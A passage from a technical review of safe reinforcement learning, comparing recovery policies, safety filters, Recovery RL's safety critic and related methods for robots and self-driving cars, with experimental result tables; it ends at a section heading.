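A CPO update sometimes produces a policy whose cost is so far above the limit that no small change can bring it back under. The algorithm then ignores reward and makes an update that only lowers the cost. Achiam and colleagues call the result a "recovery policy", but it is the same policy with slightly different parameters, not a second controller that takes over from a task policy. Its average cost recovers over many training updates, which doesn't help a robot that is already sliding towards a wall.

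The same usage appears in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which makes a strong case for training one policy. Its starting point is that Lagrangian methods correct every violation in the same way, however sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters. If the average cost is 5 above the limit and its gradient has length 10, the shortest step back to the limit has length 5/10 = 0.5. If the gradient has length 1, the step has length 5, so a correction that suits this case would overshoot badly in the first.

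CSPO therefore adds a second term to the multiplier while the cost is above the limit:

effective multiplier = λ + α × (excess cost) / (gradient length)².

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess the algorithm tries to remove at once. The extra term is zero whenever the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem. The term takes effect immediately, while λ is still adjusting.

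Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, with an average cost limit of 25 per episode. Each run lasted ten million steps over 500 epochs. In the four navigation tasks, CSPO achieved a higher reward than every other method that met the limit. In PointGoal, where a simple robot drives to goals past hazards, its reward was 23.8 at an average cost of 23.7, compared with a reward of 21.8 for a standard Lagrangian method. But on HalfCheetah, a running robot, CSPO's reward was about 2,008, while an older method called FOCOPS reached 2,871, also within the limit.

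They also measured "time to safety", the number of epochs the average cost took to fall back below 25 after exceeding it. The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lag, which is a standard Lagrangian method, and with APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 20.7 | 3.0 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 | 4.6 |
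| Humanoid | 4.9 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 26.3 | 3.2 |

CSPO recovered faster than the standard method on all six tasks, although APPO was faster still on the last three. An epoch is 20,000 steps, so even the three-epoch recovery in PointGoal took some 60,000 steps, during which the robot could have entered and left hazards many times. That is too slow for a car that has to return to safety within a second. The final policy also counts as safe with an average cost of 23.7 per episode, which is reasonable if cost measures wear or discomfort but unacceptable if each unit is a collision.

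### Editing a driving policy only where it fails

An engineer can also keep a working policy and correct only its failures, as Guan and Li do for driving. Their method, Recoverability Policy Editing, adds a correction to the frozen original policy π:

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s) δ(s).

The residual δ is a trainable network that shifts the car's planned path over the next two seconds. The shift fades to zero before the third second. The gate g is either 0 or 1. While it is 0, the car drives exactly as it did before.

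Two more networks control the gate. F estimates whether the current state is in the original policy's feasible set, and G estimates the reach-avoid value, described earlier, for returning to that set. The gate opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, which means that the original policy is heading for failure but recovery is still possible. It closes when F rises above 0.9. Between 0.3 and 0.9 the gate stays as it is, so small fluctuations in F don't switch control back and forth.

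If F is low and G is below 0.1, a closed gate stays closed and the original policy remains in control. The correction is meant to return the system to the feasible set, so it isn't applied when the system can't return, even if braking harder would make the crash less severe.

In the first of two training stages, the original policy drives in simulation to produce labels for F. If the vehicle collides or leaves the drivable area during a run, every state up to the failure gets the label 0. Otherwise, every state in the run gets the label 1. The labels reflect only what happens during the simulation, so states that would have led to a crash just after it ended still get the label 1.

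In the second stage, the original policy stays frozen while the residual and G learn together. Each practice attempt starts when F drops below 0.3 and ends in failure or with F above 0.9. The reward is 1 for recovering and 0 otherwise, with no terms for comfort, speed or progress. G starts as a copy of F and learns to predict the discounted reward. The residual learns from the difference between G's prediction and what happened. The gate stays open throughout these attempts, whatever the value of G, because attempting recovery from a state is the only way to find out whether it is recoverable.

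In one test case, a car approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s while another vehicle edges in from the side and stops to let it pass. Under the original policy, the car keeps slowing for the light, the other vehicle starts moving again, and the two collide after 14.1 seconds. The edited policy intervenes three times, for 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 seconds. It speeds the car up and moves it to the left, and the car passes with 53 centimetres to spare. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two interventions, the car crashed. Without the third, it still passed, with 45 centimetres to spare.

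Safety here means only avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, so the residual receives no penalty for driving through a red light. The other vehicle in this case was replaying recorded movements and could not react to the car. On a real road, its driver might have braked or accelerated when the car sped up.

### The results on 1,708 driving scenarios

Guan and Li then tested the edited policy on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. The original policy was unsafe in 244 of them and safe in the other 1,464. For comparison, they retrained the whole network for safety on the same training data, using ordinary reinforcement learning.

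| | Original policy | Edited policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in the 244 originally unsafe scenarios | 0 | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| Safe in the 1,464 originally safe scenarios | 1,464 | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, which is the share of old failures that the edited policy repaired. This figure leaves out 13 scenarios that became unsafe after the edit. With those included, the number of unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140, or about 43%. Retraining the whole network roughly tripled the number of unsafe scenarios compared with the original policy.

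The two methods repaired almost the same number of failures, 117 and 111. Nearly all of the edited policy's advantage comes from the scenarios that were safe to begin with, where retraining caused 593 new failures. The experiment therefore strongly suggests that a separate correction causes fewer new failures, but it gives little reason to think that one learns better recoveries.

This is mostly because the gate rarely opened. In the originally safe scenarios, it opened in 5.8% of cases (about 85) and for 1.2% of the driving time. The policy is unchanged while the gate is closed, so if the simulation is repeatable, all 13 new failures must come from those 85 cases. Roughly one in seven unnecessary interventions would then have ended in failure. Scores for comfort, efficiency and compliance with traffic rules all stayed within half a point of the original policy's on a 100-point scale.

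The gate opened in 83% of the originally unsafe scenarios (about 202) and was open 39% of the time. In the other 42 or so, no repair was possible because the gate never opened, either because F failed to detect the danger or because G classified the state as unrecoverable. Where the gate opened, the correction succeeded in at most 58% of cases. Better estimates of F and G might therefore help as much as a better residual.

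### Was the retrained policy a fair opponent?

The training data contained only scenarios in which the original policy had failed. This does little harm to the edited policy, because the gate keeps most of what it learns from affecting ordinary driving. The retrained policy had no such protection, so every update changed the weights it also used for ordinary driving, and the data contained no ordinary driving to correct the damage.

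Neural networks are known to forget under these conditions. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) took a simulated robot arm that could already do the last two steps of a four-step job and trained it on the whole job. While practising the first two steps, it forgot how to do the last two, and it ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch. They then repeated the training with replay, an extra term that kept the policy close to its old behaviour on a stored sample of old states. This time the arm completed all four steps 80% of the time.

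Replay also helps driving planners keep earlier skills. In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned planners for a new area. Without replay or another safeguard, the planners' sideways error grew by a combined 17 to 38 metres over the four original driving domains. Mixing in scenes from those domains largely prevented this. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier skills, also reduced forgetting, but the planners then adapted less well to the new area.

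A fairer comparison for the edited policy would therefore be a network retrained on both failures and ordinary driving, with replay. It would almost certainly keep far more than 59.5% of the safe scenarios, but it is harder to guess whether it could reach 99.1%. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that AI models trained on reasoning problems lost some earlier abilities even when the set of problems stayed the same. Replaying successful attempts reduced the losses.

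There is also some evidence that keeping new skills in separate parts of a network works better than retraining all of it. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts what a driving model learns from difficult cases into small add-on modules. This reduced forgetting by 41% and improved the handling of difficult cases by 48.7% compared with retraining by reinforcement learning. Unlike Guan and Li's experiment, this result suggests that separation can improve the repairs as well as protect the original skills.

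### Does separation cost performance?

Oh and colleagues prove that a separate safety controller need not limit the task policy's performance, despite a common objection that it does. They call a safety filter, a kind of shield, perfect if it intervenes only when the proposed action could take the system out of the viability kernel. A task policy that trains and runs with a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as the best policy that never fails.

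The filter turns every proposed action into a safe one, so the system stays safe whatever the task policy does. It also leaves safe actions unchanged, so any policy that never fails runs exactly as it would without the filter. The best result with the filter is therefore the best result of any policy that never fails. An ordinary learning algorithm can find it without any information about the filter, because the filter acts as part of the environment.

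A perfect filter, which allows no crashes, would block the delivery robot's shortcut because nothing can remove its 2% risk, and the robot would earn 8. It earned 9 under the CMDP, which allowed up to one crash in a hundred trips. The one-point difference comes from the ban on crashes, so a single policy under the same ban would also lose that point.

The proof also assumes that training starts inside the viability kernel, that the dynamics never change and that a perfect filter is available. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Oh and colleagues used a test environment with more than 40 observed variables, far too many for a grid, so they learned an approximate filter. When it blocks an action, a learned fallback policy (a recovery policy, in this report's terms) takes over.

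Two versions of the filter were tested on a simulated car that had to reach a goal past pillars or drive fast around a circle inside walls. One version checked each action against a learned safety value, which was sometimes wrong and let some violations through, though fewer than methods without a filter. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as standing still. This version had no violations during training in five runs of each task, and its task policy earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. It earned more in the circle task, probably because the filter kept the car from wasting training time hitting walls.

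CPO did worse than the filtered policies on both tasks after the same number of training steps (100,000 for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle). Part of that gap comes from the learning algorithms rather than safety, since the filtered policies used soft actor-critic, which reuses old data, while CPO collects new data for every update. With more training, CPO caught up on the goal task. The filter also needed its own training beforehand, and the version without violations needed an accurate simulator at every step, which a real car does not have.

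### When one policy is the better choice

Training a policy behind a filter does not reward it for being safe itself. The policy can propose driving into the wall at every step and still collect full reward, because the filter always intervenes. The filter must therefore stay in place for as long as the policy is in use, and if it fails, nothing stops the unsafe actions that the policy never learned to avoid. A single policy trained for both task and safety learns to avoid such actions itself, even if imperfectly, and keeps that ability if an external monitor fails. Two separate controllers can also work against each other.

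A single policy trained for both task and safety suits rules about averages and totals, such as a limit on wear or on time spent in a noisy area. No particular moment breaks such a rule, so it is often unclear when a recovery policy should take over. A single policy also suits dangers the system has to plan around from the start. For example, once a lorry has entered a tunnel that is too low for it, the best recovery is to stop and reverse, but a policy penalised for entering low tunnels would have taken another road.

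The argument for separation is strongest when even one failure is unacceptable, when a working task policy already exists, or when many tasks share the same machine. The viability kernel depends only on the machine and the safety rule, so it is the same for every task. A recovery policy that returns the system to it can work with any number of task policies, whereas a penalty must be checked again for each one. Guan and Li lose some of this advantage because they use the feasible set of one policy as the target. When the manufacturer updates the driving model, that set changes, and F, G and the residual all need retraining.

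## How are a task policy and a recovery policy trained together?

Guan and Li could freeze their driving policy while they trained its correction, because it already drove well most of the time. A robot learning a new task has no working policy to freeze. Its task policy at first acts almost at random, and the recovery policy has to keep the robot safe while both are still learning.

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., released 2020, published 2021) is an influential method for training the two policies together. Its task policy, recovery policy and safety critic all keep learning while the robot practises.

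### The safety critic

For a proposed action a in state s, the value that the safety critic has to learn satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the risk now in terms of the risk one step later:

Q_risk(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

Here c(s) is 1 in a violating state and 0 in any other, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over the possible next states and actions. The discount γ_risk is separate from the one for rewards. The episode ends in a violating state, so the second term vanishes and the value is 1. In any other state, the value is γ_risk times the average risk at the next step.

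Suppose a robot will hit a wall in three steps. With γ_risk = 0.8, the value is 1 at the wall, 0.8 one step before, 0.64 two steps before and 0.512 three steps before. If there is an even chance that the robot will turn away at the next step and stay safe, the value three steps before the wall halves to 0.256.

The next action a′ comes from the pair of policies that controls the robot, including any interventions by the recovery policy, so the critic's value reflects future rescues. If the recovery policy becomes reliable at turning away from the wall, the risk of approaching the wall falls, and the task policy may go closer. *RECREG* criticises this definition as a cause of needless interventions.

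The algorithm trains the critic on recorded steps. For each step, it calculates the right-hand side of the equation and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. It calculates the right-hand side with a slowly updated copy of the network, so that the training target doesn't jump after every update. Recovery RL also trains two critics and uses the higher of their two risk estimates, which helps avoid underestimating the risk.

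### What the threshold means

Recovery begins when the critic's value for the proposed action is above a threshold, ε_risk. The state-action pairs above this threshold make up the recovery set. Because the set contains pairs rather than states alone, a robot beside a wall can be allowed to move away from the wall but not towards it. The recovery policy can replace a dangerous action before the robot reaches a dangerous state.

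A violation that is certain to occur in k steps has the value γ_risk^k, so γ_risk and ε_risk together limit how early recovery can begin. In a simple navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ_risk = 0.8 and ε_risk = 0.3. Since 0.8⁵ is 0.33 and 0.8⁶ is 0.26, recovery starts at most five steps before such a violation. Their maze task used γ_risk = 0.5 and ε_risk = 0.15. Since 0.5² is 0.25 and 0.5³ is 0.125, recovery there starts at most two steps ahead.

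If a violation has probability p and would come in k steps, its value is p × γ_risk^k, so a threshold of 0.3 doesn't mean that the robot accepts a 30% risk. With a discount of 0.8, a one-in-three chance of a violation on the next step has a value of only 0.27, which is too low to trigger recovery. A 5% chance never triggers recovery, however soon the violation would come.

Such short warnings can work for the point-like robot in the navigation tasks, which has no momentum to overcome. They would come too late for the braking car, which covers 10 metres in five steps at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres, the car would crash 20 steps later even under full braking. The critic's value would then be 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, which is too low to start recovery. γ_risk would have to be above 0.94 for the value to exceed 0.3.

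A higher discount factor, γ_risk, gives earlier warnings but makes the critic less selective. When Thananjeyan and colleagues mapped the critic's values in their navigation tasks, a moderate increase in γ_risk made the estimated risk rise more gradually towards the obstacles. Too large an increase spread high values across so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

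### Pretraining on violations

An untrained critic provides no protection, so Recovery RL first trains the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task with a robot gripper and blocks, they guided the gripper towards its target and added random noise to its movements once it was close, so that it often knocked blocks over.

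These recordings need enough variety to show the different ways the robot can fail, but they don't have to show it succeeding at its task. The maze data had 10,000 steps, of which 1,163 were in violating states. The block data had 20,000 steps, but only 363 were in violating states, because most of each recording showed the gripper approaching without touching anything.

Collecting this data on real hardware means causing collisions on purpose, but people can choose and supervise the conditions, whereas a robot exploring on its own might crash at full speed. Other methods use other data, such as human demonstrations of recovery.

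### One step of the training loop

After pretraining, the robot starts to practise its task. At each step:

1. The robot executes the task policy's proposed action if the critic's risk estimate is at most ε_risk, and the recovery policy's action otherwise.
2. The algorithm records the next state, the reward and whether the robot broke the rule.
3. The algorithm stores the step in two separate memories. The task memory gets the *proposed* action and the reward, and the safety memory gets the *executed* action and the violation signal.
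4. The task policy learns from the task memory, while the critic and the recovery policy learn from the safety memory.

The task memory starts empty, and the safety memory starts with the offline violations. The critic and the recovery policy therefore keep learning from those violations even when new ones become rare.

When the recovery policy overrides an action, the two memories attribute the same result to different actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues call the change in the task memory relabelling. It helps when, for example, a robot is 10 metres from a goal on the other side of a wall and its reward is minus its distance to the goal. The task policy proposes moving right, into the wall, but the recovery policy moves the robot left instead, leaving it 11 metres from the goal.

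If the task memory stored the executed action, the task policy would learn that moving left leads away from the goal but nothing about moving right. Its estimate for moving right could stay too high, and it might propose that move indefinitely. With relabelling, the memory records that the robot ended up 11 metres from the goal after the task policy proposed moving right. Moving along the wall leaves it about 10 metres away, so that is now the better option and the robot can start to find a way round.

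The relabelled step correctly describes the environment the task policy faces, where interventions are part of the dynamics, although it misrepresents the robot's physics. The task policy learns by soft actor-critic, an *off-policy* method, meaning it can reuse old data. According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), relabelling suits such methods but biases *on-policy* ones such as CPO, which need new data for every update.

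Because the critic and the recovery policy keep learning, the effect of a blocked action can change, even within one episode. This also creates a theoretical difficulty, since the usual results about learning in a fixed environment apply to the task policy only if the critic and the recovery policy stop changing after pretraining. Thananjeyan and colleagues left formal guarantees to future work.

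### Two kinds of recovery policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy, and both of them rely on the critic to judge which actions are safe.

The first type of recovery policy is *model-free*, meaning it has no model of the robot's dynamics. A neural network takes the state and outputs one action. The algorithm calculates how a small change in that action would change the critic's risk estimate, then uses gradient descent to adjust the network so that the estimate falls. The network is fast to run, but training pushes it towards whichever action has the lowest estimated risk, even if that estimate is too low.

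The second version is *model-based*. It learns to predict the robot's next state and uses those predictions to plan:

- It generates 400 candidate sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead.
- It adds up the critic's risk estimates along each predicted path and keeps the 40 sequences with the lowest totals.
- It generates new candidates similar to those 40, and repeats the process for five rounds in all.
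- The robot executes only the first action of the resulting plan. If the next proposed action is also too risky, the planner starts again from the new state.

The plans covered 5 steps in the simple navigation tasks and 15 in the maze and block tasks. For camera images, the model predicted a compressed representation.

Planning takes more computation, but each choice depends on many risk estimates along a path, so a single bad estimate matters less. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect this is why planning worked better in the block tasks, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

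### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

The simulated experiments covered six tasks. In four, a point-like robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, and in one of these it received only camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block out of a group without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. The harder of the two added a second arm that moved back and forth through the workspace, and touching it also counted as a violation. Each method had ten runs per task with different random seeds.

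The comparison included five earlier safe-learning methods, which built safety into the task policy's own training through penalties or Lagrangian multipliers, and one that ignored safety. All six used soft actor-critic for the task, and four of the five safe methods used the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL. The methods differed mainly in how they used the critic's estimates.

The measure of performance was

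(total successes + 1) / (total violations + 1),

counted over the whole of training. A method with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, and one with 200 successes and 39 violations scores 5.0. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation.

With the planning version of the recovery policy, Recovery RL had the highest ratio of successes to violations on all six tasks. The model-free version also beat the earlier methods on the four navigation tasks, but it did much worse with the blocks. Recovery RL's higher ratio came mainly from fewer violations. On most tasks, it succeeded about as often as the best alternative or more often. The exception was the task with the moving arm, where it succeeded less often.

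Some caution is warranted about the factor of 20, because the ratio is very sensitive when violations are rare. With 100 successes, a method scores 101 if it has no violations and 50.5 if it has one. The tuning also favoured Recovery RL, because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose γ_risk and ε_risk to suit it and reused those values for the other methods with a critic, although they tuned those methods' penalties separately. A Lagrangian method might have done better with a critic that discounted future violations less.

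The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Its arms are expensive and delicate, and the cables that drive them make their movements rather imprecise. Using overhead camera images, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL with the model-free recovery policy had a ratio three times that of the next best method.

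That result comes from three runs per method, and the only other methods tested were a Lagrangian method and one that ignored safety. Recovery RL again did better than both in a second task on the same robot, where the instrument had to stay out of an invisible zone. The physical results support the ones from simulation, but they give little indication of how large the advantage would be on another robot.

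### Which parts of the method matter

Thananjeyan and colleagues then removed parts of Recovery RL one at a time on the simulated block task, without the moving arm.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No pretraining on violations | much worse performance |
| No updates to the critic or recovery policy after pretraining | a much smaller loss |
| No relabelling | the robot rarely completed the task |
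| 1,000 offline steps instead of 20,000 | still good performance |
| Fewer than 1,000 offline steps | a large loss |

Pretraining mattered more than continued learning, so the recordings already contained most of the information the critic and the recovery policy needed. This result may depend on the task. The blocks behave the same way throughout training, and the recordings came from a gripper reaching for the same target. If the task policy later learned a new way to move, it could reach states that the recordings didn't cover, and further updates might matter more.

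The result without relabelling fits the example of the robot at the wall, since the task policy never learned what its blocked proposals led to. Relabelling may not always be essential, though, because *SEVI* trains its task policy on executed actions and still reaches high success rates.

The method needed surprisingly little data. If the 1,000 steps had the same proportion of violating states as the full set, they included only about 18. Needing so few could let a real robot collect them through deliberate collisions in an afternoon without being damaged. But the simulated robot received the blocks' positions directly, and learning from camera images may take far more data.

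Recovery RL was also less sensitive to its settings than the alternatives. On the same task, it had fairly few violations across a range of ε_risk values, while the results of the penalty and Lagrangian methods varied a good deal with the size of the penalty.

### Why violations still happened

A violation under Recovery RL can happen because the critic underestimated the risk and left the task policy in control, or because the recovery policy took over and failed. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted the violations that happened while the recovery policy was in control. The table below also gives the longest possible warning of a violation that is certain to happen, calculated from the settings for each task.

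| Task | Violations during recovery, model-free | Longest warning | Violations during recovery, planning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 95% | 4 steps | 98% | 6 steps |
| Maze | 83% | 2 steps | 86% | 2 steps |
| Maze from images | 72% | 5 steps | 58% | 5 steps |
| Blocks with moving arm | 55% | 6 steps | 27% | 8 steps |
| Surgical robot from images | 0% | 5 steps | not tested | – |

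In nearly all the violations in the block task, the critic had detected the danger and the recovery policy was already in control but failed to prevent the accident. This may suggest that the critic was good enough and the recovery policy was the weak part.

The figures don't quite establish that, because Thananjeyan and colleagues count late detection as a failure of the recovery policy. If a block is already tipping over when the critic's value crosses the threshold, no recovery policy can save it, but the case still counts as a successful detection by the critic and a failure of the recovery policy.

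An engineer could separate the two explanations by resetting a simulator to the state where recovery began and searching for any sequence of actions that avoids the violation. If one exists, the recovery policy needs improvement. Otherwise, the system had already left the viability kernel, and the critic has to trigger recovery earlier, through a higher γ_risk, a lower ε_risk or better training data.

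The surgical robot had the opposite problem, in that the recovery policy was not in control during any of its violations. The critic's estimate was too low to trigger recovery, even with a threshold of only 0.05, one of the lowest in the experiments. A better recovery policy would therefore have made no difference at those moments. The critic had to infer the distance between an instrument and an obstacle from images of 48 by 64 pixels, after training on 6,000 recorded steps.

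The moving arm also caused many violations that the critic missed, especially with the planning version. These percentages don't measure how often violations happened, so a low figure in the table doesn't mean a version was less safe.

Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic could call a human supervisor instead. That is plausible for the block task, where the critic detected most of the dangers. But a person would have only a few steps to react, and on the surgical robot the critic would not have called anyone before any of the violations.

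### How Recovery RL compares with methods from 2026

By 2026, researchers were using Recovery RL mainly as a starting point or a baseline. Some comparisons include only part of it. *SafeExplorer*, for example, tests Recovery RL's relabelling rule without the learned critic, so the results don't measure how well the whole method performs.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) test the critic more directly in *Failure-Aware RL*, which studies robots that first learn from demonstrations and then improve through practice. Their method replaces Recovery RL's critic with a world model, a network that predicts the next few states and whether each one breaks a rule. The recovery policy learns from demonstrations of escapes from near-violation states. In simulation, they swapped each part for an alternative and counted the episodes with failures over a million steps of practice.

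| Task | Full method | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner as recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Recovery RL's critic led to more failures than the world model in every task. The difference was largest with the ball, which keeps rolling after the robot has hit it. The world model may do better there because it predicts the ball's path explicitly, while the critic summarizes the whole future in a single number. In the vase task, the full method's results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

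The last column seems to contradict the 2021 results, in which planning beat the learned recovery policy on the block tasks. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. The learned policy in Recovery RL had only the critic's estimates to guide it, whereas the one in the 2026 study had 120 demonstrations of successful recoveries. Recovery RL's planner also minimised risk, while Li and colleagues' planner chose the plan with the highest reward among those it predicted to be safe enough, so it may stay close to the danger if the reward is there.

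Li and colleagues also keep the recovery policy and the world model fixed during practice because they have too little failure data to update either reliably. This is consistent with the 2021 finding that updates after pretraining made only a modest difference.

*SEVI* addresses the problem seen on the surgical robot, a critic that underestimates risk. It keeps Recovery RL's Bellman equation, but its critic also estimates its own uncertainty, which is high for situations that resemble little in the training data. The recovery policy takes over if either the estimated risk or the uncertainty is too high.

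The *SEVI* experiments first measured how well an ordinary critic, which gives only a risk estimate, could tell safe runs from unsafe ones. The score was the average of the critic's accuracy on safe runs and on unsafe runs, so guessing would score 0.5. With a real robot arm inserting a USB connector, the ordinary critic scored 0.70 under familiar conditions and 0.58 with distracting objects and different cable layouts. *SEVI*'s critic scored 0.84 under familiar conditions and 0.74 with the changes.

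The researchers then counted unsafe events while the robots learned. All three versions in the table used the same recovery policy, so the differences come from the critic and the rule for switching.

| Task | Ordinary critic | *SEVI*'s critic, risk only | *SEVI*'s critic, risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the middle block from a stack (simulated) | 220 | 234 | 154 |
| Carry a nut to a peg (simulated) | 358 | 360 | 310 |
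| Insert a USB connector (real robot) | 35 | 32 | 15 |

Without the uncertainty test, the new critic was no better than the ordinary one in simulation and only slightly better on the real robot, so almost all of the improvement came from intervening when the critic had too little evidence to be trusted. The extra interventions didn't hold back learning. On the USB task, the final success rate was 83% with the uncertainty test and 68% with the ordinary critic.

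## Where does the experience of near-violations come from?

A recovery policy has to learn from states close to a violation, and such examples are scarce. A competent task policy rarely enters these states, and a real robot can't explore them freely without breaking something. Ordinary recordings also contain few of them. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot-arm demonstrations, and found that only 3.68% of the episodes included a recovery.

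To collect near-violations, engineers stage failures, start simulations close to failure, add noise to demonstrations, have people take over from failing robots, or train robots to undo their own actions. These methods differ mainly in how closely the states they produce resemble those the task policy will reach.

### Staging failures on purpose

Recordings of deliberate collisions, like those in Recovery RL, teach a critic which actions lead to a violation, but they contain no examples of recovery. A person can provide these examples by putting the system in a failed state and demonstrating how to get out of it.

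*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou et al., 2026) did this for four tabletop tasks, including stacking cubes and sweeping a table. An operator steering the robot arm recorded about 49 usable recoveries an hour, because each one required arranging the failure, correcting it and resetting the hardware. People using their own hands, filmed from their own viewpoint, recorded more than 500 an hour.

A hand moves differently from a gripper, so the robot can't copy these recordings directly. The method uses them only to learn the size of the remaining correction and how it changes over the next few moments. The robot learns directions and contact from its own recovery demonstrations. One network does both the task and the recovery, and a learned gate applies the correction signal only when the robot needs to recover.

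The table gives average success rates on the real robots, with 80 trials for each figure. The training data for every row also includes 50 successful robot demonstrations.

| Additional training data | Success from normal starts | Success from failed starts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
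| 50 robot and 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| the same recoveries, with *EgoRecovery*'s method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Adding more examples of success did not improve recovery, while adding 50 robot recoveries raised the recovery rate from 0% to over 50%. Human recoveries helped little on their own, but they were a quick way to supplement robot recoveries. Using 80 robot recoveries and no human ones gave a 60% recovery rate, for about the same recording time as the last two rows of the table.

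The failures in these tests were the same kinds as the staged ones, so the results don't show how the robot would cope with a failure nobody thought to stage. Hu and colleagues make this objection to staging in general, because a learned policy's own mistakes may not look like the ones people invent for it.

### Starting a simulator close to failure

A simulator can put a system into a dangerous state without real damage, so each practice attempt can begin where recovery is needed. For the braking car at 20 m/s, the useful starting distances lie between 40 and 50 metres, because the task policy can stop the car from further away and no policy can stop it in time from closer. If a designer sampled distances uniformly between 0 and 100 metres, only one attempt in ten would give the recovery policy useful practice. Attempts that start too close to stop still help a critic learn where the recoverable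 set ends.

Guan and Li found useful starting states by letting the original driving policy run until it got into trouble. *SimPT* (2026) does something similar for robot arms. The simulator saves a snapshot at each stage of a task, and if the run fails, a programmed expert tries to finish the task from the most advanced stage. If that fails, the expert tries earlier snapshots, and as a last resort it restarts the task. The system keeps the first successful attempt as training data. This automatically searches for a late point from which the expert can still succeed, but if the snapshot was saved before the mistake, the resulting example shows how to do the task correctly, not how to recover.

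Designers can also choose the training disturbances themselves and use the policy's own failures only for testing. *CARE* (2026) spreads its training disturbances evenly over a set range and uses 50 corrective demonstrations for each type of recovery. Its test disturbances follow the pattern of failures measured in policies without recovery, which makes the test harder and more realistic than drawing both sets from the same range.

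Even a recovery policy trained in advance can fail often. *SafeExplorer* had 255 times fewer falls than ordinary training on one simulated running robot and 43 times fewer on a four-legged one, but 8.7% of interventions on the four-legged robot still ended in a fall. The comparison also assumes a recovery controller already exists, so it excludes any falls needed to train one.

### Covariate shift

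The most common way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The network is reliable only in states similar to the recorded ones. A small mistake takes the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, where the next prediction is likely to be worse, so the errors build up. This drift into states that the data do not cover is called covariate shift.

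If a policy has a 1% chance of slipping off the demonstrated path at each step and can't get back, it has only a 37% chance of still being on the path after 100 steps. If it can recover from nine slips out of ten, the chance of a lasting slip falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of being on the path at the end rises to 90%. Examples of recovery can therefore help far out of proportion to their small share of the data.

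*RoboRecover* (2026) tested six policies on LIBERO, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks. All six succeeded at least 85.17% of the time from normal starts. When they started from states where an earlier run had gone off course, with the same task and instructions, the best policy succeeded 64.40% of the time.

One remedy is to disturb the robot during a demonstration, so that the recordings include the expert's corrections. DART, a method from 2017, adds noise for this purpose. *ARSTAG* (2026) does it in simulation by displacing the arm, or by making a grasp fail and moving the object. A programmed expert then replans from the disturbed state. The training data include the correction but leave out the disturbance, since a policy that copied it would learn to make the mistake. However, noise mostly produces states near the demonstrations, and a policy with a systematic error, such as always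 misjudging depth in the same direction, can drift much further than random noise would take it.

A recovery policy can sometimes learn from successful demonstrations alone. *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, 2021) gives the example of a taxi that has learned routes for certain passengers and destinations. If the taxi reaches a square that is unfamiliar for its current trip, it can follow a route from a different trip back to a square it knows, because the streets are the same whoever is in the car. The designer has to specify which variables the policy can ignore.

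On a grid with 500 states, a taxi that only imitated the expert still needed help in 60% of test episodes after 150 demonstrations. With the recovery policy, it almost never needed help after about 80 demonstrations. In a second task, with continuous movement, the advantage disappeared once there were enough demonstrations to cover the whole area, around 1,000.

In this kind of work, "recovery" means returning to states seen in the demonstrations, which may not be safe. If the demonstrators drove too close to the car ahead, returning to their path does not bring the system back into compliance with a rule about following distance. For recovery to satisfy a safety specification, the demonstrations that define the target states must comply with it throughout.

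### Letting people take over

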